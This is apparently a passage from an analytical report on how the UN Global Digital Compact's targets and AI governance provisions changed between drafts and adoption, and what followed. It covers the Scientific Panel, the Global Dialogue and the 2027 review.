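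The drafts support her admission better than her reassurance. The United Nations zero draft of 1 April 2024 contained numerical targets for internet access and skills, so the co-facilitators had indeed wanted them from the beginning. This is what happened to the figures afterwards:

| Subject | Draft of 15 May 2024 | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband | Under 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent | Same | Accessible to as many people as possible |
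| Internet speed | At least 10 megabits per second | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient" |
| Digital skills | 80 percent of people with basic skills, 60 percent with intermediate or advanced skills | Same | Basic skills for "as many as possible" |
| Funding for development data | Up 50 percent | Same | An increase, with no figure |
| Data available to monitor the SDGs | Up 50 percent | Same | Same |

Most of the numerical targets were still in the text in late June, so governments removed them in the last three months. Anyone could have checked in 2030 whether 80 percent of people had basic digital skills, but no one can show that a government missed a target of "as many as possible".

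The adopted text still gives Eneström's case some support. It keeps the target for SDG data and a promise to connect everyone still offline by 2030. It also includes a promise to connect every school and hospital, whereas the United Nations draft of May mentioned only schools. These commitments are measurable, and connecting everyone in six years is ambitious. But even a supporter, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, conceded that critics could call the Pact and its annexes "heavy on aspirational statements".

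Milambo's dashboard is harder to find, since the word "dashboard" does not appear in the May or June drafts. When presenting the zero draft, he had proposed a UN office that would serve as a "one-stop shop to track progress", and both later drafts included a request for the Secretary-General to produce an "implementation map" that would identify possible deadlines. He probably meant some combination of the office and the map. Governments kept the map but dropped the deadlines, and with so few targets left, a dashboard would have had little to display.

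### How the AI chapter changed

Neither co-facilitator mentioned AI when answering Lapenta, although the AI chapter changed as much as any other:

| Subject | Draft of 15 May 2024 | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert body | Panel on AI and emerging technologies, which would also help develop ways to reduce risks | Panel on AI, with annual reports | Independent panel on AI, with no reporting schedule |
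| Meetings | Annual contact group of government experts on AI safety and governance | Annual dialogue among Member States, with input from stakeholders | Dialogue among governments and stakeholders, with no set frequency |
| Money | Fund starting with $100 million in 2025 | Fund with no sum | Request for voluntary financing options |

The plan for meetings had the most complicated history. The zero draft proposed an annual global dialogue, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. In May the contact group replaced the dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. By June the proposal was for a dialogue again.

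The contact group would have brought together the officials responsible for AI safety in each government to build a shared understanding of risk management and "safety frameworks". For anyone concerned about dangerous AI systems, losing it was worse than losing the dashboard, and it was part of a wider retreat from safety language. In both drafts, governments promised to support compatible "norms, safety standards as well as risk management". In the adopted United Nations text, they promise to share best practices and promote "common understanding". The adopted text still mentions safety in a call to the organizations that write technical standards, which are mostly outside governments' direct control.

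Some changes went the other way. The adopted text lets stakeholders take part in the Global Dialogue itself, whereas the UN's June draft only let them give input. It also adds "Independent" to the Panel's name. The description of the UN's role in AI governance changed from "critical" to "important", but governments also added "shaping" to what the UN could do.

Several governments had been uneasy from the start. On 5 April Canada said it was "deeply concerned" about the scope and scale of the proposed institutions and funds. The United Kingdom wanted compelling evidence that new structures were needed, and Australia did not want to pre-empt a UN advisory body on AI that was still writing its final report. The later cuts fit these objections, though the drafts do not show which government asked for which cuts.

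In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop financing options, taking into account the advisory body's proposal for a fund, and to bring them back to the Assembly. After the adoption, the Swedish Government incorrectly listed "a capacity-building fund" among the things the Compact would establish, and Euronews incorrectly reported that it called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund.

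### Implementation

At the Carnegie Council, Eneström agreed with Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the UN University, that implementation would be the hard part. She was confident that the ITU, other UN agencies and stakeholders would push it forward. But she thought what governments did "toward their own citizens" mattered most. She said this after Dima Al-Khatib, of the UN's office for cooperation among developing countries, had urged the panel to use the UN staff already working in each country.

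This part of the Compact is the hardest to check. Each government carries it out according to its own "national policies and priorities". In the May draft, the co-facilitators invited governments to include the Compact in their existing progress reports on the SDGs. By June this had become a general invitation to submit contributions, and the adopted text has no such invitation. The Group of 77 had raised a related problem in April, complaining that the zero draft listed many commitments without specifying who was responsible for them.

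Eneström also praised the "true follow-up section", which she said would stop the Compact from becoming a document that governments "put on the bookshelves". There is one, and it includes a high-level review and a progress report from the Secretary-General, as Milambo told the panel. It is thinner than what the two of them had proposed:

- In April, Milambo announced a "biannual" high-level meeting, which probably meant one every two years.
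- The May draft had a single review in the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026, along with annual progress reports from that year.
- The June draft moved the review to the following session and left open how often it would be repeated.
- The adopted text has one review, in the session that opens in September 2027, and one report to prepare for it.

Milambo had argued in April that technology was moving fast enough to require regular review. Governments agreed to a first formal review three years after the Compact's adoption but did not commit to a second.

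The Compact led to some institutional changes fairly quickly. Governments had asked for a proposal to turn Gill's office into a permanent coordinating body. By spring 2025, negotiators wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be among the UN bodies supporting the new AI institutions, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

### The Scientific Panel

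The Carnegie moderator compared the proposed Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and asked what form the new Panel should take. Eneström credited the UN's advisory body on AI with much of the idea. She wanted the Panel to be "truly scientific and inclusive" and linked to policy decisions.

The first two conditions can conflict. AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries and companies, so a panel chosen only for research records would be similarly concentrated, while one chosen to balance regions might pass over leading specialists. Eneström did not discuss this, but Vilas Dhar, a member of the advisory body, denied that there was a conflict. He called inclusion "a practical necessity" because, in his view, the public heard about AI mainly from a few loud voices with commercial motives, and good science needed researchers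 from elsewhere to correct them.

That addresses the concern about commercial bias better than the concern about expertise. The companies that build advanced AI systems hold much of the best evidence about them, and a more diverse panel would still have to obtain it.

Eneström's condition about policy went back to a question Costa Rica had asked in April. Its delegate said the Panel and the Dialogue would inform decisions, but asked where those decisions would be made. The delegate saw a "vacuum" there and wanted a dedicated body for emerging technologies.

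The co-facilitators' June draft said the Panel's reports would inform the Dialogue, which was at least a partial link, but governments removed that sentence too. The adopted text makes the Panel independent, multidisciplinary and geographically balanced, which meets Eneström's first two conditions reasonably well, but it does not connect the Panel to the Dialogue or to any decision. The details went to a new round of talks in the Assembly, as she had told the audience they would.

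### The AI bodies since 2025

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain co-led those talks. In August 2025 the Assembly created both bodies by consensus, and Eneström's conditions are a fair standard for judging what it agreed.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. It must produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report for the Global Dialogue, which restores a weak form of the link she wanted. The experts can tell governments what the evidence shows but cannot recommend what to do about it. The climate panel works the same way, and this limit probably makes the reports easier for rival governments to accept.

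The Global Dialogue does not make decisions either. Under the spring 2025 draft that CADE described, two co-chairs would choose each year's topics and then write a summary of the discussion, which no government would have to agree to. The answer to Costa Rica's question from April 2024 is therefore still the one Eneström gave at Carnegie, the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations.

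The consensus did not last, and the Assembly had to vote to appoint the Panel's members in February 2026. It approved them 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. The Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. That September, the United States rejected international regulation of AI.

This is a serious problem for the claim of universality, because many of the leading AI companies are American. Neither body can regulate anything, so the contradiction is smaller than it may look. But the United States had joined the consensus on the Compact in 2024 under a different administration, and because the agreement was non-binding, the next administration did not need to withdraw from it. At Carnegie, Eneström did not discuss what would happen if a major AI power changed its position.

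### The 2027 review

Governments already disagree about the scope of the high-level review, and the Compact's wording is broad enough to allow this. The review is to assess progress against the objectives and identify "emerging opportunities and challenges", which could cover almost anything that has happened in AI since 2024. The Assembly's President must appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to settle the format before September 2027.

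The review's scope matters for AI because the 2025 draft resolution would have had the same meeting examine the Panel and the Global Dialogue. A broad review could strengthen the two bodies' mandates, or give governments that dislike them a chance to cut those mandates back. A narrow review would leave both bodies alone and only count what governments have done, and there would be little to count because most of the numerical targets are gone.

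### Eneström after New York

All of Eneström's known remarks on implementing the Compact came before it was adopted. She has continued to speak in public as ambassador to South Africa, but on other subjects.

Eneström came closest to digital policy in a radio interview on 4 December 2025 with Womanity (2025), a programme about women in leadership. According to Womanity's summary, she discussed the rise in digital violence against women and the responsibility of governments, technology companies and the police to prevent it. The Compact has provisions on the same problem, but the summary mentions neither the Compact nor AI. In September 2026 she spoke at a university event on climate change and reproductive health. Smith's (2026) report on the event, *Sweden, SA bring youth voices into climate, health policy talks*, does not mention technology policy.
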